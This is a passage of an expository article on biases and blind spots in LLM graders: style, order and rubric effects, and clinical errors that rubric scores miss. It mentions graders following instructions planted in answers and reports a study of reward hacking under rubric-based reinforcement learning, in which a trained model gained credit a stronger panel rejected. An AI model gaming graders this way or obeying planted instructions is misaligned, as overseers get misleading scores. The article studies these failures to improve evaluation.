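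When the graders scored the two versions separately from 1 to 7, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. When they compared the versions directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt allowed ties.

Tripathi and colleagues also took pairs of ordinary chatbot answers, rewrote the one that the grader had rejected, and asked again. One answer in this set wrongly put the number of people boarding a bus at 15 (it was 38), and the assertive version called this "indisputable". The graders changed their minds far more often when comparing:

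| Change to the rejected answer | Preference flips, comparison | Preference flips, separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordier | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Some of these flips may not be due to tone. OpenAI's o3-mini may also have made the answers clearer as it rewrote them, and Tripathi and colleagues report no results for a neutral rewrite. But the rewrites were the same for both methods, so this can't easily explain why flips were almost four times as common with pairwise comparison.

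A more serious objection is that separate scores may react less to tone only because they react less to everything. Tripathi and colleagues partly answer this. They took answers that broke formatting rules, made them more assertive, and tested them against answers that obeyed every rule. Pairwise comparison became much less accurate when the assertive answer broke only one or two rules, while separate scoring stayed about as accurate as before. Separate scores were therefore sensitive to broken formatting rules at least, though they can miss subtler differences, as the many ties in Liu and colleagues' test showed.

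The four graders are weak by current standards. The newer studies don't repeat the whole experiment with the same answers graded both ways, but they do show that strong graders still react to style in comparisons. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, added source labels and citation markers to answers without changing the content. GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Even the last two figures are high, because the graders could choose a tie and that was the correct answer.

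Newer studies disagree about length bias. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 graders (below 0.011). *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of about 0.25, and the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. GPT-4o mini and GPT-OSS-120B were graders in both studies, so the choice of grader can't fully explain the difference. The summaries differed by only 13 or 14 words on average, but that is enough to add a fact to a short summary, so part of the preference may be justified. People aren't immune to length bias either, since the attorneys in JudgmentBench reversed their preference when the weaker memo became the longer one.

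### Winners with nearly equal scores

Yagubyan's two OpenAI graders usually picked a winner even when they scored both answers almost the same. The graders scored each answer 50 separate times, and the average gap between the two answers in a pair was 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1 mini. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can amplify weak or nonexistent differences.

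The scores do contain some evidence of a difference, though. An answer's score varied by about 0.6 points from run to run, so the gap between two averages of 50 has a standard error of

$$0.6 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{50}} = 0.12.$$

If the graders saw no difference within any pair, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.1. The observed gaps are two to four times as large, so at least some of the winners had a small but consistent advantage.

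Pairwise comparison magnifies such differences, as it did in Anand's study. This is useful when one answer explains the interaction more clearly, but harmful when one answer has a firmer tone.

### Order in comparisons

Yagubyan reports a position bias too. GPT-4o mini favoured answer "A" on 21 of 29 questions and GPT-4.1 mini on 17, but only the first result was statistically significant. That result is hard to interpret because the order varied at random between runs and answer A always came from GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini may have favoured its own answers rather than whichever answer came first.

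Swapping the order of the same two answers gives cleaner evidence. Anand's graders favoured the answer shown first by 8.6 points. When Zarei and colleagues allowed no ties, their four graders picked the same position in both orders, and therefore chose different summaries, on 24% to 53% of pairs. The direction of the bias depended on the prompt's layout. With the article before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second in both orders for 1%. With the article after the summaries, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of eight combinations of grader and layout, the grader favoured the summary next to the article. A hospital that moves the patient's notes from the top of the grading prompt to the bottom could therefore reverse its grader's bias without noticing.

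The bias also varies between graders. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which also used news summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 908 order-affected results. It chose the second position both times in 794 of them and the first both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such results and favoured the second position much less strongly.

Answer order still biases more capable graders. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between a sound research design and a copy with a planted flaw, and they often chose the sound one in only one of the two orders. In those cases, Claude Opus 4.6's reasons for the correct choice identified the flaw 92% of the time, so it could recognise the flaw and still pick the flawed design when the order was swapped. A grader might likewise notice a wrong dose in one order and still prefer the answer containing it in the other.

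### Order in rubrics

The order of the score options can also bias a grader that scores one answer at a time. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave six open models a five-point scale with a description of each score and shuffled the options. Across ten orderings, every score appeared twice in each position, so an unbiased grader would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite bias, choosing the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose all five positions about equally often.

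The order of the criteria also affects scores when a grader judges several together. Moving a criterion up or down the list shifted its average score by up to 0.80 points on the five-point scale. HealthBench avoids this bias by checking one criterion per call, but RAND recommends having the grader read the whole rubric at once, which leaves the bias in place.

Averaging over the ten orderings, instead of always using the standard one, changed which of four answers ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. These figures overstate the effect of the bias, because even GPT-OSS-120B's top answer changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Averaging also produces fractional scores, which can break ties between whole-number scores.

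Shuffling the options helped the strongly biased graders most. GPT-OSS-20B's correlation with human ratings rose by about 0.08, while for some other graders it hardly changed. Using three orderings gave 70% of the gain from using ten, while repeating the standard order ten times gave only 8%. Telling the grader to ignore the order of the options had almost no effect, but adding worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

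When the goal is to rank systems, an order effect in a rubric does less harm than a bias toward certain styles, because it mostly raises or lowers the scores of all answers alike.

### What the remedies cost

Grading each pair in both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as ties doubles the number of grader calls and discards many verdicts. At the rates Zarei and colleagues found, only 94 to 152 of 200 questions would have a winner. If only a benchmark average is needed, randomising the order stops the bias from favouring one side throughout, without extra grader calls. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) always showed the reference answer first, and acknowledges that a position preference could therefore have shifted its win rates. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) suggests using a grader's internal activations in one order to predict whether its verdict will change in the other, which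 avoids grading every pair twice. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies don't provide for closed models.

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't reduce bias from style, because an assertive answer is assertive in either position. Tripathi and colleagues had already combined both orders in their comparisons.

Length bias is harder to correct without removing something useful. Zarei and colleagues made the models revise their summaries until they were close to a target length, which cut the longer summary's share of wins from 74% to 57%. But first drafts met the target only 7% to 60% of the time, depending on the model, so the graders mostly judged texts the models wouldn't normally have produced.

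The alternative is to estimate what the win rate would have been at equal length. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) reports that this raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, and a ranking based on human votes from 0.81 to 0.95. That human ranking was itself adjusted for style, which probably makes the correction look better than it is. Any length adjustment, including HealthBench Professional's deduction, also removes some of the credit a clinical reply earns for asking about a symptom such as bleeding, because the question adds words.

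Allowing ties sounds harmless, but in plain comparisons it made order effects worse in six of Zarei and colleagues' eight settings. Ties became much more common when the graders first wrote an analysis for each criterion and then compared the answers on that criterion. These are GPT-5-mini's results with the article first:

| Method | Verdict depends on order | Same winner in both orders | Tie in both orders |
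|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 27.1% | 72.9% | – |
| Choice or tie | 39.2% | 48.2% | 12.6% |
| Analysis by criterion, then choice or tie | 18.2% | 14.9% | 66.9% |

The last method is the most consistent, but it rarely picks a winner. Nobody checked whether people would also rate the tied summaries as equal. If they wouldn't, the method loses the main advantage of pairwise comparison, which is distinguishing answers of similar quality.

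Naming the criteria in the prompt isn't enough to prevent bias. Tripathi and colleagues told their graders to judge only the format and to ignore length and order, but the graders still picked winners between answers with equally good formatting. Stricter instructions can reduce bias, but they can also make graders overlook real differences in quality. Zhao and colleagues paired a slightly less specific answer that had citations with a more specific one that didn't. GPT-5.5 picked the answer with citations in 50.5% of cases, and the strictest instructions to ignore citations cut this to zero. But such instructions also made graders call ties on another set of pairs, where two people had agreed in 91 of 100 cases that the answer without citations reasoned more completely. Accuracy on plainly wrong answers stayed at 93% or more, so an evaluator who checked only those wouldn't notice the mistaken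 ties.

Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by having a model remove the citation styling before comparing the answers. The graders then chose the better answer in at least 96.5% of cases, with one extra model call per comparison. In a legal memo, however, a citation is often part of the argument, and removing it would hide whether the lawyer found the right case.

Researchers can also train a grader to resist these biases. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples with altered order, length and format, and rewarded it for giving consistent verdicts when scoring and comparing the same answers. Its agreement with human verdicts on one test set rose from 69.6% to 76.8%, though this doesn't measure how much bias is left.

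### Circular preferences

A grader that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A hasn't produced a usable ranking. Scoring each answer separately prevents such cycles, because a reply with 16 points ranks above one with 14, which ranks above one with 10. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) makes this point about any method that reduces each answer to one number. This consistency comes from using numbers and isn't evidence that the ranking is correct.

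How often a grader's preferences are circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) depends on the grader and on how close the answers are in quality. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo compare three chatbots' answers to the same question. Its preferences were circular on 4.0% of questions when the chatbots clearly differed in strength and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 21% to 23%, only slightly better than the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each pair (2 of the 8 possible outcomes are circular). On long answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

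Order bias seems to cause many of these circles. When Zarei and colleagues kept only the sets of three summaries where the grader picked the same winner in both orders for every pair, at most 1.7% were circular. But only 117 to 365 of the 800 sets remained, and they were probably the easiest to rank.

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reports that between 33% and 50% of news articles had at least one circle among their summaries, where A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Each article had eight summaries, which gives 56 possible groups of three. If just 1% of these groups were circular, independently of one another, 43% of articles would have at least one circle.

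Comparing every reply with one fixed reference hides circular preferences but doesn't prevent them. Suppose a grader prefers reply A to the physician's reply, the physician's reply to C, and C to A. If the physician's reply is the reference, A wins and C loses, so A ranks above C. The contradiction doesn't show up because the grader never compares A with C. With a different reference, the ranking might change.

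Xu and colleagues used each of 20 chatbots in turn as the anchor. On average, two of the resulting rankings put only 61% of the chatbots in the same place, though some of the differences were probably swaps between chatbots of nearly equal quality. Comparing every chatbot with every other brought the length-adjusted ranking slightly closer to the human one (a correlation of 0.964, up from 0.950), but required 190 comparisons per question instead of 19.

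The choice of anchor matters more when the anchor is unusually strong or weak. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 models as anchors on 750 questions. The correlation between each anchor's ranking and the ranking from all pairs ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. The worst anchor was the strongest model, o3. It beat all the others on about 500 questions, so comparisons with it on those questions couldn't show which of the others was better.

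For the same reason, a physician's answer is a poor anchor for ranking the systems if nearly all of them beat it or nearly all lose to it.

### A test on clinical answers

A fair test of which method is less biased on clinical answers has to compare the effect of style with the effect of something that matters clinically. Counting how often verdicts flip isn't enough, because pairwise comparison also magnifies real differences between answers.

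Researchers could start with 200 replies to patients and write several versions of each: a neutral rewording, a firmer one, a longer one with no new information, and one that leaves out an important item, such as the INR check. Physicians would confirm that the reworded versions have the same content as the original. Several graders would then score every version on a general scale and against physicians' criteria, and compare it with the original and with a physician's reply, in both orders.

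Suppose the firmer version wins 65% of its comparisons with the original, and the version without the INR check wins 20%. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the firmer tone is then worth

$$\frac{\ln(0.65/0.35)}{\ln(0.80/0.20)} \approx 0.45$$

of an INR check. If the firmer tone adds 0.1 points to a separate score and the missing check costs 1 point, the tone is worth only 0.10 of a check, and separate scoring is the less biased method even though its scores move less. The neutral rewording shows how much of the effect comes from rewording alone. Length would need its own ratio, since a method could resist a firm tone and still reward padding.

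The physicians would also have to decide in advance where a firmer tone is harmless. A reply that sounds certain about a doubtful dose is worse than one that admits the doubt, so a grader is right to score it lower.

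## Clinical errors that rubric scores miss

A grader can apply a rubric consistently and without bias and still give a dangerous answer a good score if the rubric has no criterion for the mistake. Suppose the AI model's reply to the warfarin patient had ended "and keep taking your warfarin, at twice your usual dose, unless they tell you otherwise". The antibiotic already increases warfarin's effect, so doubling the dose could cause serious bleeding.

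Advice to double the warfarin dose wouldn't change the reply's score. The reply would still earn the points for the INR check and plain language, and it would avoid the deduction because it doesn't tell the patient to stop taking warfarin. The strict grader would give it 10 points out of 20, and the lenient one would give it 16, as before. The physician who wrote the rubric worried about patients stopping the drug and didn't consider that they might double the dose. She could add a criterion about dose increases, but it wouldn't catch a reply that recommends ibuprofen for a headache or says an INR of 6 is nothing to worry about.

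### Adding one error to an answer

*When Rubrics Fail*, a University of Oxford study from September 2026, tested how clinical errors affect rubric scores. The researchers listed 13 types of error that earlier work had found in AI models' medical answers, and revised the list after feedback from clinicians. Some are wrong facts, such as a wrong dose or threshold (for example, the blood pressure to aim for). Others concern urgency, such as telling patients to wait when they need care (under-triage) or sending them to hospital unnecessarily (over-triage). The list also includes fabricated studies, overconfidence and missing safety advice.

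OpenAI's o3 answered questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, a benchmark built from clinical cases posted online. Two other models decided which types of error each answer could contain. For example, a wrong dose can only appear in an answer that discusses medication. For the main results, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then added one error to the answer and left the rest unchanged.

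A program rejected edits that changed too much text. Another model checked that the error was of the intended type, read naturally and could plausibly affect diagnosis or management. Failed edits were retried once. This left 6,344 pairs of answers that differed only in the error. Each benchmark's usual grader scored both versions separately on the same rubric.

Twelve clinical reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) looked at 117 HealthBench pairs, nine for each type of error. Two reviewers saw each pair with the changed words highlighted and judged whether the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They judged that it could in 80.3% of the 234 reviews.

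That average is more reliable than the verdicts on individual errors. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of pairs, but two people who each say yes 80.3% of the time would agree on 68.4% by chance. Most of the disagreement concerned fabricated evidence, overconfidence, over-triage and unsupported extra diagnoses. On the other nine error types, the reviewers agreed on 84% of pairs and said yes 87% of the time. Every pair contained an error, so the results don't show how often the reviewers would have said yes to a harmless edit.

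### How often the score changed

The study's main measure is the *paired AUROC*:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{original scores higher}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{tie}).$$

This is the original answer's win rate against the damaged copy. A value of 1 means the original always scored higher, and 0.5 means the scores don't help tell the two apart.

| Benchmark | Original higher | Tie | Original lower | AUROC |
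|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks, and in some pairs the damaged answer scored higher. Many of these reversals are probably grading noise, which should favour the original about as often as the damaged copy. Subtracting the "lower" column from the "higher" column therefore gives a rough estimate of the share of errors that really lowered the score: 20% on HealthBench, 9% on LiveMedBench and 3% on HealthBench Professional.

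The HealthBench AUROC works out at about 0.62 for the nine error types that didn't divide the reviewers, so the types that did divide them don't explain the weak results.

HealthBench Professional separates strong models better than the original HealthBench does, but its scores changed least when errors were added. Its rubrics averaged 2.2 criteria per question, compared with 11.5 in the HealthBench sample. So a benchmark can rank models well and still provide very little evidence that their answers are free of serious mistakes.

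Longer rubrics don't solve the problem by themselves. On HealthBench, the AUROC was 0.573 for questions with the fewest criteria (up to 6) and 0.597 for those with the most (16 to 31). The longer rubrics produced fewer ties, but often by scoring the damaged answer higher.

### Errors that physicians can foresee

Whether an error lowered the score depended heavily on its type. These are the HealthBench results for nine of the 13 types:

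| Error | Reviews that said it could change care | Original scored higher | AUROC | Answers with no criterion about the changed fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 100% | 72.8% | 0.846 | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 60.5% | 0.774 | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | 94% | 56.7% | 0.761 | 47% |
| Over-triage | 72% | 46.6% | 0.675 | 47% |
| Omission | 94% | 33.6% | 0.615 | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 31.3% | 0.593 | 41% |
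| Wrong dose | 100% | 19.9% | 0.541 | 72% |
| Wrong threshold | 100% | 15.8% | 0.518 | 88% |
| Fabricated evidence | 50% | 18.8% | 0.516 | 95% |

(A contraindication is a reason not to give a particular patient a treatment, such as isotretinoin in pregnancy.)

Wrong doses and wrong thresholds are the most worrying errors in the table. Every reviewer thought they could change the patient's care, but the AUROC of rubric scores for detecting each was statistically indistinguishable from chance.

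The last column suggests why. The researchers had three models judge whether each question-specific criterion addressed the altered fact. Only 8% of the criteria did, and 66% of the damaged answers had no such criterion. A physician writing a rubric for a question about chest pain will naturally include emergency care, but she can't list every number an answer might get wrong or every study a model might invent.

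The study reports that question-specific criteria about the changed fact did better than generic criteria shared between questions, with AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.54. Other question-specific criteria had an AUROC of 0.51, close to chance, as one would expect of criteria about something else.

Even 0.61 is low for a criterion about the very fact in question. By the same subtraction as before, such a criterion registered the error only about a fifth of the time. Suppose the damaged reply to the warfarin patient recommends an INR check "in the next few weeks" instead of "in the next few days". The criterion "advises an early INR check" is relevant, but a lenient grader may still award the points. The researchers conclude that missing criteria are the main limitation, but loose wording and careless grading seem to matter too.

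### Coverage and specificity

A generic criterion such as "the response must be medically accurate" covers any clinical error, but the grader must know enough medicine to notice it. A specific criterion gives the grader the necessary knowledge, but only about one fact.

The Oxford researchers measured this trade-off on 490 questions from MedHallu, a dataset that pairs each correct medical answer with a plausible false one. They used a generic rubric that they had written themselves and two kinds of model-written rubric, one made of general principles suited to the question and one made mostly of specific facts. These are the AUROCs for three graders:

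| Rubric | Average number of criteria | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12 | 0.583 | 0.649 | 0.794 |
| General principles | 8 | 0.626 | 0.658 | 0.669 |
| Specific facts | 29 | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.826 |

Specific facts helped the weakest grader most and nearly closed the gap between the graders. This supports the argument that a model can apply an expert's criteria even if it knows less medicine than the expert.

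For GPT-4.1, the generic rubric did at least as well as the specific one on easy and medium questions. The specific rubric was clearly better only on hard questions, where it raised the AUROC from 0.641 to 0.792. Removing its fact-checking criteria lowered the AUROC to 0.662 and raised the share of ties from 4% to 39%.

These results are close to a best case for specific rubrics. The model that wrote the rubrics could read most of the abstract of the study behind each question, so the criteria often contained the facts that the false answer got wrong. A small language model that only checked whether the abstract supported an answer did almost as well. Someone writing a HealthBench rubric doesn't know which fact a future answer will get wrong.

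### Stronger graders and longer answers

Because GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, the researchers also had two newer models grade 2,039 HealthBench pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.656 and GLM 5.2 reached 0.619, compared with 0.608 for GPT-4.1. Ties remained the most common result for all three.

Gemini detected some errors much better than GPT-4.1 did. Its AUROC was 0.780 against 0.512 for unsupported extra diagnoses, and 0.722 against 0.591 for wrong diagnoses. But all three graders had AUROCs close to 0.54 for wrong thresholds. A better grader can apply the existing criteria with more medical knowledge, but can't deduct points for a wrong number that no criterion covers.

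The graders also often disagreed about individual pairs. Any two graders gave the same result (original higher, tie or original lower) on only 51% to 59% of the pairs. They disagreed mainly on the generic criteria, where GPT-4.1 and Gemini had a kappa of 0.31, compared with 0.75 on the question-specific criteria.

Errors were harder to detect in stronger models' answers. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.664 in answers by the weak medical model OpenBioLLM-70B and 0.608 in answers by o3. Length accounts for part of the difference, since o3's answers were more than twice as long. One wrong number probably affects the score less when the rest of a long answer satisfies the rubric.

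### Criteria for known errors

Adding criteria for the kinds of error that models are known to make only partly solves the problem. The researchers wrote a criterion worth −7 points for each of their 13 error types and had GPT-4.1 apply them to the HealthBench answers. Under the matching criterion, GPT-4.1 flagged 91% of the fabricated studies, 86% of the cases of over-triage and 62% of the wrong treatments, but only 31% of the wrong doses, 17% of the wrong thresholds and 2% of the omissions.

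The false alarm rate on the original answers was below 2% for almost every error type. The exception was failure to seek information, which GPT-4.1 reported in about 45% of the originals.

The high detection rate for fabricated studies was misleading. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, GPT-4.1 still flagged 29 of them as fabricated, sometimes because it treated the publication date as being in the future. It also flagged 8 of 10 real studies from before 2024. The grader was apparently flagging answers for citing a specific study, whether or not the study was real. It raised few false alarms on the original answers, probably because they rarely cited one.

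A developer who used this criterion to improve a model would therefore teach it not to cite studies, including real ones.

### Looking up the claims

The other remedy is to check the answer against outside sources, which doesn't require a rubric author to anticipate the error. GPT-4.1 split each answer into about 32 claims, searched the web for each one, and judged whether the results supported it. The test used 380 HealthBench pairs in which both versions had received the same rubric score. It excluded omissions because a missing sentence contains no claim to look up.

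The checker identified the error as a claim in 88.7% of the damaged answers and flagged it as unsupported in 87.5% of those cases, so it caught about 78% of the errors. It did particularly well on wrong doses and fabricated studies, two of the error types that rubric scores missed most often.

However, the checker also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 answers, of which 50 contain a serious error. The checker would flag about 39 of the 50 and about 525 of the other 950. Only 7% of the flagged answers would contain a serious error, and a physician would have to read more than half of the 1,000 answers to find those 39.

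That estimate treats every flag on an original answer as a false alarm, which may be too harsh because nobody verified the originals and o3 makes mistakes. Better sources would probably help, since a general web search may not find support for a correct but obscure medical claim. The researchers considered MedScore, a more thorough checker that uses a medical library, but it produced about 170 claims per answer, and checking them all would have exceeded their budget.

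### Planted errors and natural ones

Planting errors shows whether a score responds to a mistake, but not how often models make it. If leading models almost never get a dose wrong, their benchmark scores may be fairly accurate even though the rubrics miss wrong doses. The mix of errors was also artificial. Fabricated studies made up 23% of the HealthBench pairs because they can be added to almost any answer.

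Natural errors may be easier to detect indirectly. A model that doesn't know the antibiotic strengthens warfarin might recommend the wrong dose, but it would probably also fail to explain the interaction and lose those 6 points. In the experiment, o3 wrote the rest of the answer, and it often knew the relevant medicine. But a natural misunderstanding can shape a whole answer and make it more convincing than an answer with one altered sentence.

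Clinicians could estimate how often rubrics miss serious mistakes by collecting real answers that contain them and checking whether the rubric has a criterion for each mistake. If such mistakes are rare, they would need to review many answers to find enough of them.

### A failed law exam with 90 points

A grader can also miss natural errors that a criterion covers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three AI models take the exam for membership of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment. The official examining committee marked the models' work. GPT-4o also marked it, using the correct legal analysis and eight criteria from the committee's documents.

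| Model | Total, committee | Total, GPT-4o | Legal provisions, committee | Legal provisions, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37/100 | 88/100 | 0/30 | 28/30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30/100 | 90/100 | 0/30 | 28/30 |
| Bielik (a Polish model) | 8/100 | 85/100 | 0/30 | 28/30 |

The pass mark was 50, and the committee found errors serious enough to disqualify all three models regardless of their scores. Claude cited articles that don't exist, and Bielik dated its judgment before the appeal it was deciding. The committee found that GPT-4.1's judgment looked authentic at first glance but dealt with a legal problem that wasn't in the case.

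The criterion on legal provisions required GPT-4o to check whether the cited law existed and applied to the case, but GPT-4o still gave all three models 28 of 30 points. Its marks for language were much closer to the committee's, which suggests that it mostly rewarded writing that sounded like a judgment.

A severity correction wouldn't fix GPT-4o's marks. Subtracting 50 points from each would bring two of the totals close to the committee's, but Bielik would get 35, when the committee gave it 8. The committee's marks for the best and worst work differed by 29 points, while GPT-4o's differed by 5.

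This single test used three answers and a grader from 2024. A current model might well flag an article that doesn't exist, especially if it could look up the statute. But the criteria were also broad. A criterion such as "Cites the provision on supplementing documents and applies it to the missing certificate" would have been harder to award by mistake than one giving 30 points for using the right law.

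A model grader may also follow instructions planted in the answer, and Nagl concludes that no rubric grader is yet robust to manipulation.

### Training on rubric scores

The blind spots matter more when developers use rubric scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If extra claims earn points and wrong claims don't lose any, training encourages longer answers with less checking.

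In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions with rubrics. The grader was the weak GPT-4o mini in one set of runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then regraded the answers on the same rubrics.

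At regular intervals during training, the researchers calculated how much of the model's credit for newly met criteria the whole panel rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o mini as the grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

With the weak grader, the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger grader, the score was still improving when training ended.

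Both graders wrongly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, only implied the required statement, or mentioned the right topic without making the right claim. Each kind of mistake accounted for roughly a third of the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. The lenient grader in the warfarin example makes the third kind when it counts "can affect your warfarin" as an explanation of the interaction.

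Even when a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, was used for training, strong model graders with the rubric preferred the trained model, while those without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less factually correct, less concise and less relevant. This is direct evidence that training on rubric scores can reduce accuracy while improving completeness.

It is less clear how far the result applies elsewhere. The graders who preferred the original model were also AI models, not physicians. These rubrics had only positive weights, so an answer could never lose points for a false statement. HealthBench's rubrics do deduct points, which should weaken the incentive for errors that physicians foresaw.

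Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, got a better result with rubrics that included deductions for unsafe advice. A model that could see what happened later in a patient's hospital stay wrote the rubrics. The researchers used them to train an 8-billion-parameter model to recommend the next step in a patient's care, then merged the trained model with its original version. The merged model scored higher than GPT-5 on completeness (80.9% against 59.6%) and accuracy (80.7% against 69.7%).

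So the trade-off isn't inevitable, but this study is a weak counterexample. The accuracy score came from the same kind of rubric that the researchers had used in training, and an error that no criterion covered wouldn't have lowered it. The model's answers were also nearly three times as long as GPT-5's, at about 8,300 characters against 3,000. Under HealthBench Professional's length correction, the extra 5,300 characters would cost almost 16 points, more than twice the model's overall lead of 7. (That correction was designed for a different benchmark, so the comparison is only a rough guide.)

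### Whether a physician's answer would expose the error

A grader that compares an answer with a physician's doesn't need a criterion for each possible mistake. If the physician writes "keep to your usual dose" and the AI model writes "double your dose", the contradiction is easy to see. None of these studies tested whether this kind of comparison catches the errors that rubric scores miss.

Earlier experiments come close to answering the question, but none does. In Chen and colleagues' test, one answer was a flawed copy of the reference, so the flaw was much easier to find than it would be if the two answers had been written independently. In the Polish exam, GPT-4o had the correct legal analysis and still missed basic errors, but it scored each judgment alone instead of choosing between two.

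The Oxford researchers' material would allow a direct test. For each of the study's 1,723 HealthBench Professional pairs, a grader could compare each version with the physician's answer in both orders, for a total of 6,892 comparisons. The test would also need some harmless edits to show whether the grader was reacting to the error or just to a change in the text.

A reference answer would probably help most with wrong doses and thresholds, as long as the physician mentioned the number. The physician told the warfarin patient not to stop the drug but didn't mention the dose, so a grader would need its own medical knowledge to see that doubling it is dangerous. Fabricated studies and unsupported extra diagnoses are even harder to catch, because the reference doesn't contain them. The grader would have to distinguish harmful additions from useful ones, since marking down every addition would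 bias it towards the reference.

Even if the grader notices every error, an error doesn't change the win rate when the answer would have lost anyway. This is true of most answers from a model that loses 60% of its comparisons. Reference-anchored comparison might therefore expose errors better in strong models, which win more often, unless the grader also reports how serious each loss is.
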